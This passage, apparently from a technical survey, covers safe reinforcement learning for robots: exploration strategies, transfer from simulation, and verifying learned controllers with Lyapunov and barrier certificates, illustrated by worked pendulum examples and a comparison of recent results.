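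Such limits are a simple form of safe exploration. They may be enough for an arm bolted to a table in an empty room, but not for the pendulum, because separate limits on angle and speed still allow combinations from which no controller can recover.

A learned model can also be wrong in a way that hides danger. Nguyen-Tuong and Peters give the example of a pendulum at its unstable balance point. It will probably fall left or right, but a model that averages the two outcomes predicts that it will stay where it is.

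They want the robot to address poor coverage by continuing to learn during use, because the important regions often become known only while it is working. This makes verification harder. In one experiment they describe, a seven-joint arm learns within seconds to trace a figure of eight. When someone attaches a water bottle to the arm, its model adapts in real time and it follows the path more accurately. This is good evidence that adaptation improves tracking, but it doesn't show what the arm might do before the model has adjusted.

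### Models that engineers can analyse

Early adaptive controllers used parametric models, which are fixed equations with a few unknown numbers, such as the pendulum's weight. Nguyen-Tuong and Peters explain that engineers kept these models partly because they make the control law easy to write down, but mainly because they allow rigorous stability analysis. However, the equations leave out effects such as the stretch of elastic cables, so fitting them to real data can produce physically impossible values. More flexible models, including neural networks and Gaussian processes, can represent these effects, but Nguyen-Tuong and Peters call sophisticated learning algorithms for control "difficult to analyze if not impossible".

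That verdict was too strong even in 2011, because the same survey cites stability analyses for two schemes that use flexible learned models. In one, the controller uses the model to cancel the robot's nonlinear forces, as the pendulum's controller cancels the predicted gravity. In the other, the model learns from the corrections that a conventional feedback controller still makes.

For a more general solution, Nguyen-Tuong and Peters suggested statistical learning theory, which might provide bounds on a model's error. Engineers could then use these bounds to derive conditions for stability. Suppose such a bound showed that the pendulum's model predicts the torque from gravity to within 0.2 N·m at every state. The error would then act like an outside push of up to 0.2 N·m, and the earlier calculation for such pushes would apply.

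Standard bounds on error don't quite fulfill this hope. They usually limit the average error on data like the training data, but a large error at a single state may be enough to make the rod fall. They also tend to assume independent samples from a fixed source. Kober and colleagues point out that a learning robot's data usually violate this assumption, because the policy it is learning helps determine which data it collects.

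Later work has made more progress by assuming more about the robot. Brunke and colleagues describe stability proofs for neural-network policies whose Lipschitz constant is small enough, and for an adaptive controller whose network keeps its modelling error below a set bound. Both kinds of proof give hard guarantees, but those based on Lipschitz constants often require a particular structure in the dynamics, such as the action entering linearly, as the pendulum's torque does. Extending them to robots in general was still an open problem in 2021.

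Nguyen-Tuong and Peters complained that control research had neglected uncertainty, and they expected probabilistic methods to help. They were largely right, and Gaussian processes appear throughout the methods that Brunke and colleagues review. The resulting guarantees can still fail in practice. A controller that plans several steps ahead through a nonlinear model has to approximate how its uncertainty spreads, and Brunke and colleagues warn that these approximations can lead to violations of the probabilistic constraints. One alternative is to train a neural network to predict the band within which the robot's path will lie, but the band can be too narrow if the training data are not exhaustive.

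### Why robots changed their behaviour gradually

Kober and colleagues call safe exploration a key issue for robots and say that general reinforcement learning research often neglected it. They support this with a few references and with practical experience: hardware is expensive and wears out, and repairs take labour and long waits. One exception they mention is a 2002 method by Perkins and Barto, in which the learner can switch freely among controllers designed with Lyapunov functions because every switch is safe.

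Most robot learning had no such protection, so the choice of algorithm mattered more. Learning a value function, an estimate of future reward, in principle requires data from the whole state space, including the dangerous parts. Policy search, which improves the current policy in small steps, needs data only from around the robot's present behaviour.

Deisenroth and colleagues add that value functions are often discontinuous. Their example is a pendulum with a weak motor, whose value function jumps at the boundary where the torque is just too small to swing it up. The running example has a similar boundary between states where the rod can still stop in time and states where it cannot. A smooth approximation blurs this jump, so it is likely to be least accurate at the edge of the safe region.

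Kober and colleagues describe the best-documented case for gradual change, an experiment with the children's game ball-in-a-cup. A robot arm had to swing a ball on a 40 cm string and catch it in a cup. A person first guided the arm through the movement, but when the robot repeated it, the ball missed the cup by several centimetres. Policy search then adjusted the movement's 217 parameters. In five runs of about an hour each, the robot first caught the ball after 42 to 45 attempts and was catching it regularly after 70 to 80.

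Starting from a demonstration removes the need to explore everywhere. Kober and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that knowing roughly which states a good policy visits turns reinforcement learning from a provably intractable problem into one whose data and computation requirements grow only polynomially. However, the robot then finds only improvements close to the demonstration. They compare this to the high jump, where generations of Olympic athletes refined older techniques before one of them discovered the backward "Fosbury flop".

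The experiment shows that a robot can learn a hard task in few trials while staying near a known movement. It is weaker evidence of safety. The equations that generated the arm's movement always settle at their goal, but Kober and colleagues note that this ensures the planned movement is stable and cannot guarantee that the arm carrying it out is stable. A person also had to reset the ball after every attempt.

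Another team also used a value-function method to teach a different arm the same game, after reducing the swing-up to 324 states and five actions. The arm needed 220 to 300 attempts in simulation and another 40 to 90 on the real arm. The two experiments used different robots and divided the task differently, so they do not show which approach is safer.

The two approaches have since become less distinct. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) describes many current algorithms as having a neural network that learns the value of each action and a separate policy that learns to choose actions with high values. These algorithms bring value functions back into robot control, so the values must again be estimated accurately.

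### Randomness in the action or in the parameters

A learner has to vary its behaviour to find out what works better. Deisenroth and colleagues distinguish two places to add the variation. Exploration in action space adds random noise to each command:

$$u_k = \pi(x_k) + \varepsilon_k.$$

Exploration in parameter space changes the policy's numerical parameters. The learner can draw new parameters at every step, or draw them once and keep them for a whole trial.

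Suppose the pendulum's learner adds a fresh random torque every 0.02 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1 N·m. The random part of the command then typically jumps by about 1.4 N·m from one step to the next, but most of this noise cancels out over time. If we ignore gravity and feedback, a second of noise typically changes the rod's speed by 0.14 radians per second, while a constant extra torque of 1 N·m would change it by 1 radian per second. Deisenroth and colleagues warn that the robot's dynamics wash out the noise, so the learner has trouble judging the noise's effect, and that the jumps in the commands may damage the robot.

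Suppose the policy is $u = -k_1\theta - k_2\omega$ and the learner varies $k_1$ instead, drawing one value per trial from a normal distribution with mean 12 and standard deviation 2. The torque changes smoothly as the rod moves, which is gentler on the motor, and the learner can reproduce any successful trial by reusing its $k_1$. This is still not safe, because the rod settles only if $k_1$ exceeds 9.81, and about one draw in seven is below that.

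The random part of the torque also grows with the angle, because $k_1$ multiplies $\theta$, so exploration is largest where the motor has the least torque to spare. The standard deviation of the random part is 0.2 N·m at 0.1 radians and 0.8 N·m at 0.4 radians, where the motor has only 1.18 N·m left after countering gravity.

Deisenroth and colleagues often find it beneficial on real robots to keep the exploration noise fixed for a whole trial or to change it slowly. They also report from experience that adding noise at every step sometimes makes the learner less likely to get stuck on a mediocre policy. Their advice on avoiding damage concerns rough commands, but a smooth command can still drive an arm into a person.

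### Changing the objective or changing the exploration

Deisenroth and colleagues suggest that a learner can explore cautiously by avoiding large changes to its policy or by being explicitly discouraged from entering undesirable regions of the state space. García and Fernández drew a broader version of this distinction in their 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning. According to Brunke and colleagues, the survey separates methods that add a safety factor to the objective from methods that use outside knowledge to change the exploration.

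The difference matters most for the first accident. If the pendulum's learner has no model and loses points whenever the rod passes 0.5 radians, it can learn about the penalty only by incurring it. Outside knowledge can protect the robot from the first trial onward, but someone has to supply it. Kober and colleagues give several examples, including demonstrations and a hand-written policy that supplied corrective actions while a robot dog adapted its walk to new surfaces.

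Changing the objective may also fail because learners often discount later rewards, so future penalties may count for too little. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step and 50 steps per second, the penalty for a fall two seconds from now counts for less than 0.003% of the penalty for a fall now. Kober and colleagues point out that a discount factor that is too low can make even the optimal controller unstable, and they conclude that discounted objectives are frequently unsuitable for robot control.

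Kober and colleagues find that policy search often handles hard limits badly. Machine-learning researchers commonly relax such limits, but Kober and colleagues reject this where engineers set the limit to protect the robot.

The field soon outgrew the 2015 classification. By 2021 the literature on safe reinforcement learning had grown from tens of publications to more than a thousand, according to Brunke and colleagues. They sort its recent work into four trends: safe exploration, caution about risk, constraints on expected cost, and robustness to disturbances. They also include methods from outside reinforcement learning proper that correct a learner's unsafe actions without changing the learner. The number of publications is a poor measure of how well the methods work, and their review describes much of the work on constrained reinforcement learning as confined to "rather naive simulated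 tasks".

### Exploring in simulation instead

A robot can make mistakes in simulation without breaking anything, but in 2013 Kober and colleagues found that relatively few researchers had copied a policy directly from simulation to a robot and kept a high level of performance. They listed a handful of successes, mostly in navigation, basic robot soccer and walking with several legs.

They attribute this to small simulator errors that accumulate, especially when the robot is unstable. Suppose a controller applies torques computed in simulation to a rod near upright, without measuring the real rod's angle. If the real rod starts 0.001 radians away from the simulated one, the gap grows to about 0.011 radians after one second and about 0.26 after two. Feedback can correct this gap, but only if the policy also works on the real dynamics. Tasks in which the robot returns to a safe state by itself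 transfer much better.

Learned simulators add another danger. Deisenroth and colleagues report that a learned model may contain negative masses or negative friction, and that policy search often exploits these errors. Negative friction would let a simulated robot gain energy by moving, so a policy that depends on it will fail on the hardware. All three early surveys recommend models that represent their uncertainty, and Kober and colleagues also suggest adding noise to the simulation to keep the learner from relying on the simulation's details.

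A related technique, domain randomisation, trains the policy on many simulated robots or scenes with randomly varied properties. Brunke and colleagues cite a quadrotor that learned to fly by camera only in randomised simulated scenes, which improved its collision avoidance in the real world. Most research robots that use reinforcement learning now train in simulation, so the judgement that direct transfer is rare no longer holds.

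The new practice of training policies in randomised simulators makes learning safer by moving most of the dangerous trials off the hardware, but it does not certify the resulting policy. Brunke and colleagues place domain randomisation among the methods that only encourage safety. A randomised simulator may still omit an effect that matters, and El Mabsout likewise warns that policies trained in simulation may fail to transfer because the real dynamics differ.

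### Control theory and reinforcement learning compared

The early surveys mostly covered safety from a machine learning perspective. Brunke and colleagues compare control theory and reinforcement learning within one mathematical framework. Control theory starts with a model and gives guarantees for known operating conditions, but a controller designed for the worst case usually performs poorly. Reinforcement learning starts with data and adapts easily to new situations, but without formal guarantees. Brunke and colleagues consider combining the two promising, and stress that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement.

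This last point is almost a logical truth, and it explains much of the disagreement between the traditions. Control engineers can prove more because they make stronger assumptions about the robot.

The methods with the strongest theorems are not always the best tested in practice. The review found that researchers who improve a known model while keeping its guarantees mostly test their methods on abstract numerical examples. Those who encourage safety in reinforcement learning mostly use simulated robots, though grid worlds are also common. Methods that certify or correct a separate learned controller have the largest share of experiments on real robots, but they too are tested mostly in simulation.

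A method tested on a two-variable equation is hard to compare with one tested on a simulated walking robot. Brunke and colleagues call for common benchmarks based on realistic physics and have released an open-source set, safe-control-gym. With shared tests, researchers could see which method breaks its constraints less often on the same task, but not whether a method's assumptions hold for a particular robot in a particular building.

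### What richer requirements cost

In later surveys, guarantees still depend on a model. El Mabsout wrote in 2022 that verification requires a model accurate enough to support claims about the controller, and that work on adding safety to reinforcement learning, including proofs that a policy never explores unsafe regions, was "in its infancy". The 2025 review of Lyapunov and barrier methods also ties hard constraints to accurate models.

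The requirement itself can also make verification harder. El Mabsout gives the example of an oven whose temperature must always stay below 400 °F. A richer requirement lets the oven get hotter, provided that within one second it drops below 400 °F and then stays there for ten seconds. A computer can check the simple requirement by following only the oven's state, but for the richer one it must also track time, which adds at least one timer to the state. On a grid with 500 points per axis, a single timer multiplies the number of points by 500.

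In their 2026 survey of formal methods for robot policies, Manganaris and colleagues find that, across the field, existing methods that handle richer requirements scale less well. They expect researchers to accept somewhat weaker guarantees in order to handle larger systems, though better algorithms could prove this forecast wrong.

The table compares the early surveys with the later ones. The last column gives the present standing of each early judgement.

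| Question | Surveys of 2011–2013 | Later surveys and experiments | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can data cover the state space? | No (Nguyen-Tuong and Peters) | Incomplete training data can still make predicted safety margins too small (Brunke and colleagues) | Agreed |
| Do guarantees need prior knowledge? | Engineers kept fixed equations so that they could prove stability (Nguyen-Tuong and Peters) | Yes, usually a model (Brunke and colleagues; El Mabsout) | Agreed |
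| Can anyone analyse flexible learned controllers? | Difficult, perhaps impossible (Nguyen-Tuong and Peters) | Yes, for some neural networks and some kinds of dynamics (Brunke and colleagues) | Partly overturned |
| Does policy search suit robots better than value functions? | Generally yes (Kober and colleagues; Deisenroth and colleagues) | Many current algorithms learn both a policy and a value function (El Mabsout) | Less clear-cut |
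| Do policies transfer directly from simulation? | Rarely (Kober and colleagues) | Often, but without a guarantee (Brunke and colleagues) | Overturned |
| Does reinforcement learning research neglect safe exploration? | Often (Kober and colleagues) | More than a thousand publications on safe reinforcement learning by 2021 (Brunke and colleagues) | Overturned, though the problem remains open |
| Where should safety enter? | Through small policy changes or penalties for dangerous states (Deisenroth and colleagues) | Through the objective or the exploration (García and Fernández), or by correcting actions (Brunke and colleagues) | Classifications differ |
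| What should come next? | Error bounds from statistical learning theory (Nguyen-Tuong and Peters) | Common benchmarks (Brunke and colleagues); weaker guarantees for larger systems (Manganaris and colleagues) | Hopes and forecasts differ |

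## Proving safety with Lyapunov and barrier functions

A learner can find the best possible policy for its reward and still leave the robot unstable. Kober and colleagues warned that discounted rewards can have this effect, and a system with one state is enough to show it:

$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k.$$

Left alone, the state grows by 20% per step. Suppose the learner minimises the total of $x^2 + 10u^2$ over all future steps, with a discount factor of 0.5, so that each step's cost counts half as much as the one before. The lowest achievable total from state $x$ has the form $p x^2$, and it satisfies

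$$p x^2 = \min_u \left[\, x^2 + 10u^2 + 0.5\,p\,(1.2x + u)^2 \right].$$

Solving for the best action gives $u = -Kx$ with $K = 0.6p/(10 + 0.5p)$. Substituting this into the equation gives $0.5p^2 + 2.3p - 10 = 0$, so $p \approx 2.73$ and $K \approx 0.144$. The closed loop is then $x_{k+1} \approx 1.056\,x_k$, so a state that starts at 1 passes 200 within 100 steps.

The learned controller is optimal for the discounted cost even though it is unstable. The cost grows by about 11.5% per step while its weight halves, so the total stays finite, and stronger control would add more to that total now than it would remove later. A discount factor of 0.5 is unusually low, and for this system anything above about 0.59 gives a stable controller. With no discounting, the best gain is 0.488 and the state shrinks by 29% per step. But the threshold depends on the dynamics and the cost, so the designer of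 an unfamiliar robot doesn't know where it lies and needs to prove stability separately.

### What the two functions must satisfy

Put the target at $x = 0$. A Lyapunov function $V$ for the closed loop satisfies

$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0, \qquad V(f(x,\pi(x))) < V(x) \quad \text{for every } x \ne 0.$$

For the one-state system, $V = x^2$ is a candidate Lyapunov function. A gain of 0.488 multiplies $V$ by 0.51 at every step, which proves that the state settles. A gain of 0.144 multiplies $V$ by 1.115, so the candidate fails. No other $V$ would work for that gain, because the system is unstable. In general, though, a failed candidate does not prove instability, because another candidate might work.

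The lowest achievable cost, $J(x)$, is a natural candidate. Without discounting, $J$ falls at every step by exactly the cost just paid, so it is a Lyapunov function whenever every state but the target has a positive cost. With a discount factor $\gamma$ the relation becomes

$$J(x_{k+1}) = \frac{J(x_k) - c_k}{\gamma},$$

where $c_k$ is the cost at step $k$, and $J$ falls only if $c_k > (1-\gamma)J(x_k)$. In the example $c_k$ is $1.21x^2$ and the right-hand side is $1.36x^2$, so $J$ rises.

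Settling at a target and staying out of danger are different requirements, and a barrier function deals with staying out of danger. The safe set consists of the states with $h(x) \ge 0$, and every state in it must satisfy

$$h(f(x,\pi(x))) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

After $k$ steps, $h$ is at least $(1-\alpha)^k$ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative. With $\alpha = 1$ the robot may reach the edge of the safe set in one step, while $\alpha = 0.1$ lets it use at most a tenth of its remaining margin in each step. Engineers also use this condition to correct a learner's actions as the robot runs. Sign conventions vary, and *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* defines the safe set by $h \le 0$.

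For the pendulum, $h = 0.5 - |\theta|$ looks like the obvious choice, but it fails because it ignores speed. A better function for a rod moving towards the limit at $+0.5$ radians is

$$h = 5(0.5 - \theta) - 9.81(\cos\theta - \cos 0.5) - \tfrac{1}{2}\omega^2.$$

As in the earlier energy balance, $h$ is the energy that the motor can still remove, net of gravity, minus the energy of motion. In the earlier unrecoverable state, at 0.4 radians and 0.5 radians per second, $h$ is about $-0.05$. If the motor opposes the motion with its full 5 N·m, $h$ stays constant, and with any less it falls. A controller can therefore apply any available torque while $h$ is well above zero, but must brake fully when $h$ reaches zero, or slightly earlier if it acts only every 0.02 seconds.

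A Lyapunov function also provides a barrier function. If $V$ falls everywhere in the set where $V \le c$, then $h = c - V$ can only grow there, so the set is invariant.

### The linear case, and why a proof covers only a region

For a linear closed loop $x_{k+1} = Ax_k$, the search for $V$ reduces to one matrix equation. Choose any positive definite matrix $Q$, such as the identity, and solve

$$A^{\top} P A - P = -Q$$

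for a symmetric matrix $P$. The system settles from every starting state exactly when the equation has a positive definite solution, and then $V = x^{\top}Px$ is a Lyapunov function that falls by $x^{\top}Qx$ per step. The equation is linear in the entries of $P$. There are 3 unknowns for two states and 78 for twelve.

Take the pendulum near upright with the control law $u = -20\theta - 6\omega$, and approximate each 0.02-second step by adding 0.02 times the present rate of change. With $Q$ equal to the identity,

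$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.02 \\ -0.204 & 0.88 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = 63.3\,\theta^2 + 5.93\,\theta\omega + 5.01\,\omega^2.$$

As before, the linear proof holds only while the motor torque stays below its limit of 5 N·m. With this controller, that means within the ellipse $V \le 2.15$, which extends to 0.187 radians and 0.67 radians per second. Inside the ellipse, using the true sine instead of its linear approximation changes the decrease in $V$ by at most 1%, so the proof also holds for the nonlinear pendulum. But the ellipse contains only about 12% of the states from which some controller could keep the rod within its limit. Most of the other states may also be safe under this controller, but the proof with this $V$ doesn't cover them.

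Checking that $V$ falls throughout a box would not prove the whole box safe. One corner of the smallest box around the ellipse represents a rod at 0.18 radians, moving outward at 0.6. With the motor at full torque, $V$ falls from 4.49 to 4.38 in one step, but the angle rises to 0.192 and the state leaves the box for a region where $V$ has not been checked.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) use a standard remedy in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*. They find the lowest value of $V$ among the states outside the box that the system could reach in one step, and certify only the states inside the box where $V$ is lower. $V$ can only fall from a certified state, so the system cannot leave the box. The certified states form a region of attraction, a set of starting states from which the system converges to its target.

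Disturbances weaken the conclusion further. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* requires $V$ to fall under the worst disturbance within a known bound, everywhere except a small ball around the target. If pushes on the pendulum can reach 0.2 N·m, the $V$ above is certain to fall only where the combined size of angle and speed exceeds about 0.04. The proof then shows the rod ends up within about 0.04 radians of upright and stays there.

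### Training a certificate and searching for violations

For nonlinear systems there is no general recipe for $V$. Researchers long searched among polynomials, but some stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function. One is

$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + x_1x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2,$$

which Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use as their opening example. A neural network can take many more shapes, so recent work trains one as the Lyapunov function, often together with a second network for the policy. The procedure is a loop:

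1. Sample states from the region of interest.
2. Adjust the networks to reduce a penalty such as $\max(0,\ V(f(x,\pi(x))) - V(x) + \delta)$, which is zero when $V$ falls by at least $\delta$.
3. When the penalty is zero on the samples, have a solver search the whole continuous region for a state that violates a condition.
4. If the solver finds one, add it to the samples and return to step 2. If the solver proves that none exists, stop.

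Only the last search produces a proof. Yarbrough and colleagues illustrate an intermediate round with an eight-unit network that divides the square from −10 to 10 into 16 pieces. The candidate violates a condition in ten of the pieces, and each of those ten yields a state for the next round of training.

Solvers are slow, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli first look for violations with a faster method that starts from random states and moves each one in the direction that makes $V$ rise most. This search can find violations but can't prove that there are none, so they still call the solver after further training. They also use networks that are positive away from the target by construction, so they only have to check that $V$ falls. On their pendulum, the best of these designs passed its first formal check in all five runs, while an ordinary network needed more than five rounds on average.

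The loop may never end. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, ran it from scratch on a cart that balances a pole and never obtained a certificate that passed. They succeeded in all their runs after adding a stage before the loop that draws samples from inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction. For the cart and pole, that region filled less than 1% of the training box, so nearly all random samples would have fallen outside it.

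Checking is also hard in principle. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that verifying Lyapunov functions made of ReLU networks is co-NP-complete. Anyone can quickly confirm a violating state once it is found, but every known method of proving that there are none can take exponential time.

### Satisfiability solvers and branch and bound

Early work on neural certificates mostly used satisfiability solvers such as dReal for the search. These solvers take a formula like "$x$ is in the region and $V$ does not fall at $x$" and try to show that no $x$ satisfies it. More recent work often uses α,β-CROWN, a tool first built to check image classifiers and other neural networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial from the same group as the 2025 experiments, explains how the tool works.

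The tool writes the whole condition, including the dynamics, policy and $V$, as a chain of simple operations. It bounds each nonlinear operation with one straight line below and one above, then combines these bounds into a single linear lower bound on the quantity that must stay positive. The minimum of a linear function over a box is at a corner and takes almost no time to compute. If the minimum is not positive, the tool splits the box, as in the branch-and-bound method described earlier, and the lines fit more closely on each half. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

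A small example shows why straight lines help. Suppose we want to prove that

$$F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.5x + 0.3$$

is positive for $x$ between −1 and 1. If we bound the terms separately, the ReLU is at least 0 and $-0.5x$ is at least $-0.5$, so all we know is that $F \ge -0.2$. That is inconclusive, and it takes two cuts to finish the job. But on this interval $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \ge 0.5x$, which immediately gives $F \ge 0.3$. The linear bound keeps track of the fact that both terms depend on the same $x$. According to *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, dReal uses only ranges of values and runs only on ordinary processors.

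In 2025 experiments by Li and colleagues, dReal took nearly 11 hours on a standard two-state oscillator, while α,β-CROWN took 4 seconds. α,β-CROWN was 30 to 10,000 times faster across six two-state problems, and dReal gave no answer on the cart and pole. The developers of α,β-CROWN ran this comparison, and some of the gain comes from the hardware, but these factors are unlikely to explain differences this large.

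The tool can also help with training, because its bounds change smoothly with the network's parameters. A learner can therefore adjust the parameters to improve the bound as well as the values at sampled states. The tutorial reports that for a quadrotor confined to a vertical plane, this produced a certificate that was five times faster to verify than one from the counterexample loop.

Yarbrough and colleagues instead use the fact that a ReLU network is exactly linear on each of many flat-sided pieces. They list the pieces and check them one at a time. On each piece, they need to check only the corners to show that $V$ is positive, and the slope of $V$ is constant, so only the dynamics are nonlinear. They report listing the pieces over 150 times faster than competing tools and proving stability for systems on which current verifiers fail.

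### From hand-made functions to quadrotors

In 2002, Perkins and Barto let a learner switch among safe controllers, but a person had to supply the Lyapunov function, for example from the machine's energy. Their guarantee held from the first trial, though only for machines that someone already understood well. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits Chang, Roohi and Gao's *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019) with popularising the alternative, in which a neural network learns the Lyapunov function together with the controller and a solver looks for counterexamples.

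Certified regions have since become much larger. In 2025, Li and colleagues certified an average area of 2,946 rad²/s for a pendulum with a strong motor, while the best earlier method they tested reached 488. For the cart and pole, they certified a volume of 306, compared with 0.93. Part of the improvement came from letting the training box grow along paths that converge, because a fixed box limits how large the certified region can be.

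The table shows that the number of states has grown much less. Volumes for different machines have different units, so only rows for the same task can be compared, and even those treat time differently. Li and colleagues report average sizes over five runs and example times for the check alone. Ledesma Martin and Pauli report averages, and their times include training.

| Work | System | States | What is proved | Size of region | Time |
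|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | Convergence close to the target | 2,946 | 4 seconds |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) | Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | Convergence close to the target | 821 | 4 minutes |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Steering along a circle | 2 | Convergence close to the target | 122 | 4 seconds |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) | Steering along a circle, quadratic $V$ | 2 | Convergence close to the target | 56 | 73 seconds |
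| Li and colleagues (2025) | Cart and pole | 4 | Convergence close to the target | 306 | 21 hours |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | Invariance of one set only | Not given for that set | 58 hours |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | Nothing; sampled paths converge | $1.2 \times 10^9$, unproved | – |

For the planar quadrotor, the solver checked only a very thin shell, where $V$ lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. If $V$ decreases everywhere on the shell, no path can cross it from inside, so the enclosed set is invariant, meaning that a quadrotor that starts in the set never leaves it. This may be what a safety engineer most wants to know, although it doesn't show that the quadrotor settles.

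On the steering task, Ledesma Martin and Pauli also tried a plain quadratic $V$, of the form that solves the linear case. Its certified region was on average more than twice as large as that of their best neural network. On the pendulum, the network's region was larger by a similar factor. A designer should probably try the quadratic first, since it is quicker to check and can certify a larger region.

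Other groups have certified machines that the table leaves out. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses dReal to verify a learned controller for a three-state system, an iron ball held up by a magnet. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) gives six to twelve states as the limit for counterexample-guided training with exact verification. I would treat twelve with caution because Li and colleagues found that none of the earlier methods they considered gave any region for their twelve-state quadrotor, and their own result for it is unproven.

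### Training a barrier function with the policy

The same loop can produce barrier functions. Researchers jointly trained a policy network, a network that estimates future reward, and a barrier function network on three standard simulated tasks. In Mountain Car, a car has to climb a hill without backing up too far. In Pendulum, a rod has to swing up without passing through a forbidden range of angles. In CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole without leaving its stretch of track.

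An optimiser then checked the barrier conditions over the whole state space. Mountain Car and CartPole passed the first check, and Pendulum needed four rounds. Learning took 148 seconds on average, compared with 103 for the same algorithm without a barrier.

The guarantee applies only to the finished policy, not to training. The car entered the forbidden area early in training and stopped doing so only after the 31st episode, so on real hardware the damage would already have happened. The method also requires the exact dynamics. The optimiser proved that the policies were safe, but the experimenters tested only in simulation whether they reached their goals.

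### Random dynamics

If the dynamics include chance, $V$ may rise on an unlucky step even though the system is safe overall. The usual replacement is a supermartingale, a non-negative function that does not rise on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k\right] \le V(x_k).$$

If $V$ is at least 1 on every unsafe state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of $V$ at the initial state.

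Suppose each step multiplies the state by 0.5 or by 1.2, with equal probability, and that states of size 1 or more are unsafe. With $V = x^2$, the average factor is $(0.25 + 1.44)/2 = 0.845$, so $V$ falls on average, although each step has a 50% chance of increasing it. Starting from $x = 0.1$, the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most 1%. Using $V = |x|^3$ gives an average factor of 0.93 and a bound of 0.1%. With $V = x^4$, the average factor is 1.07, which gives no bound. The system is the same in all three cases, so a weak bound may be due to a poor choice of $V$ even when the robot is safe.

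For stochastic systems, researchers have trained neural networks as supermartingales, and *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses neural Lyapunov functions. Verification is harder than for deterministic systems because the solver must bound an average over all possible disturbances. Some systems also cannot be guaranteed safe forever. If random pushes of unlimited size keep arriving, the robot will eventually leave any bounded safe set, so one can only prove that the probability of leaving within a given time is small.

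### How certificates fail

Some published certificates, such as the one for the twelve-state quadrotor, have never been formally checked. Li and colleagues simulated over a million paths from inside the quadrotor's supposed region of attraction, and all of them converged. If the starting states were random, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million fail. But longer searches still found states where $V$ does not decrease, so $V$ is not a valid Lyapunov function. When they left out the counterexample stage for the cart and pole, every network passed the test on sampled paths but failed the formal check. The controllers may still have worked despite their invalid certificates.

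Most of these formal checks leave out a small area around the target, so they can miss errors there. Li and colleagues found that the published code for *Neural Lyapunov Control* forces the controller to output zero at the target. That is correct for the pendulum but wrong for following a curved path, where the wheels must stay turned. In the path-following case, the target is therefore not a resting point, and the proof of convergence to it is unsound. They found a similar fault in the controllers released for a later method. One of these, for a simple mass that should stay still at its target, applied 37% of the maximum force there.

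A solver can also give a correct proof about the wrong dynamics. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), on the stability of a planar quadrotor, replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network to avoid sines and cosines, which are difficult for verifiers. This is reasonable for comparing verifiers, but a proof about the network applies to the original equations only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

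Rounding is a subtler problem. In an example from the tutorial by Li and colleagues, the solver accepts a certificate if

$$V(x_{k+1}) - V(x_k) + 0.1\,V(x_k) < 10^{-6}$$

everywhere in a box. The tolerance itself does little harm, because $V$ still has to fall wherever it exceeds $10^{-5}$. But in the single-precision arithmetic common on graphics processors, neighbouring numbers near 100 are about $8 \times 10^{-6}$ apart. If $V$ is that large, rounding alone can exceed the tolerance, and a margin that small means nothing. The optimiser in the barrier experiments reports a bound on its own relative error along with each answer. As long as that bound is below 100%, the true value has the same sign as the computed one, and the sign is all that the proof needs.

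### Certificates found by AI

AI systems do now find Lyapunov functions. Every trained network in this section is an example, though the result is hundreds of numbers that nobody can check by hand. A formula is easier to check. For the system with no polynomial Lyapunov function, the mathematicians who devised it gave $V = \ln(1 + x_1^2) + x_2^2$. Its rate of change is

$$\dot V = -\frac{2\left[x_1^2\,(1 - x_2 + x_2^2) + x_2^2\right]}{1 + x_1^2}.$$

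Since $1 - x_2 + x_2^2$ is never below 3/4, this is negative everywhere except at the target. This short algebraic proof covers the whole plane without restricting it to a box, excluding any area or rounding.

Alfarano, Charton and Hayat trained a language-model-style network to propose such formulas in *Global Lyapunov Functions* (2024). They produced training examples backwards, choosing a function first and then constructing a system that it proves stable. The network did better than existing algorithms on polynomial systems and also found functions for some non-polynomial systems. Ledesma Martin and Pauli used the AI assistants Claude and Gemini to develop and debug their checking software, and reviewed the results themselves.

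The check on $V$ is the same no matter who or what proposed it. Finding Lyapunov functions is therefore a good task for an AI that is sometimes wrong, provided that something else checks its answers. If the AI also writes the proof, a proof assistant can verify each step in exact arithmetic, which avoids rounding errors. Finding Lyapunov functions faster would also reduce the work of recertifying a controller after a change.

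Many controllers are themselves large networks, though, and for those, most of the checking still has to be done even if $V$ has a simple formula. A better search also cannot enlarge the set of states from which the motor is strong enough to recover, or correct a wrong weight in the model.

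## Computing every state a learned controller can reach

A Lyapunov or barrier function proves safety indirectly, and someone has to find the function first. Reachability analysis computes every state the closed loop could reach from a given set of starting states, without needing such a function.

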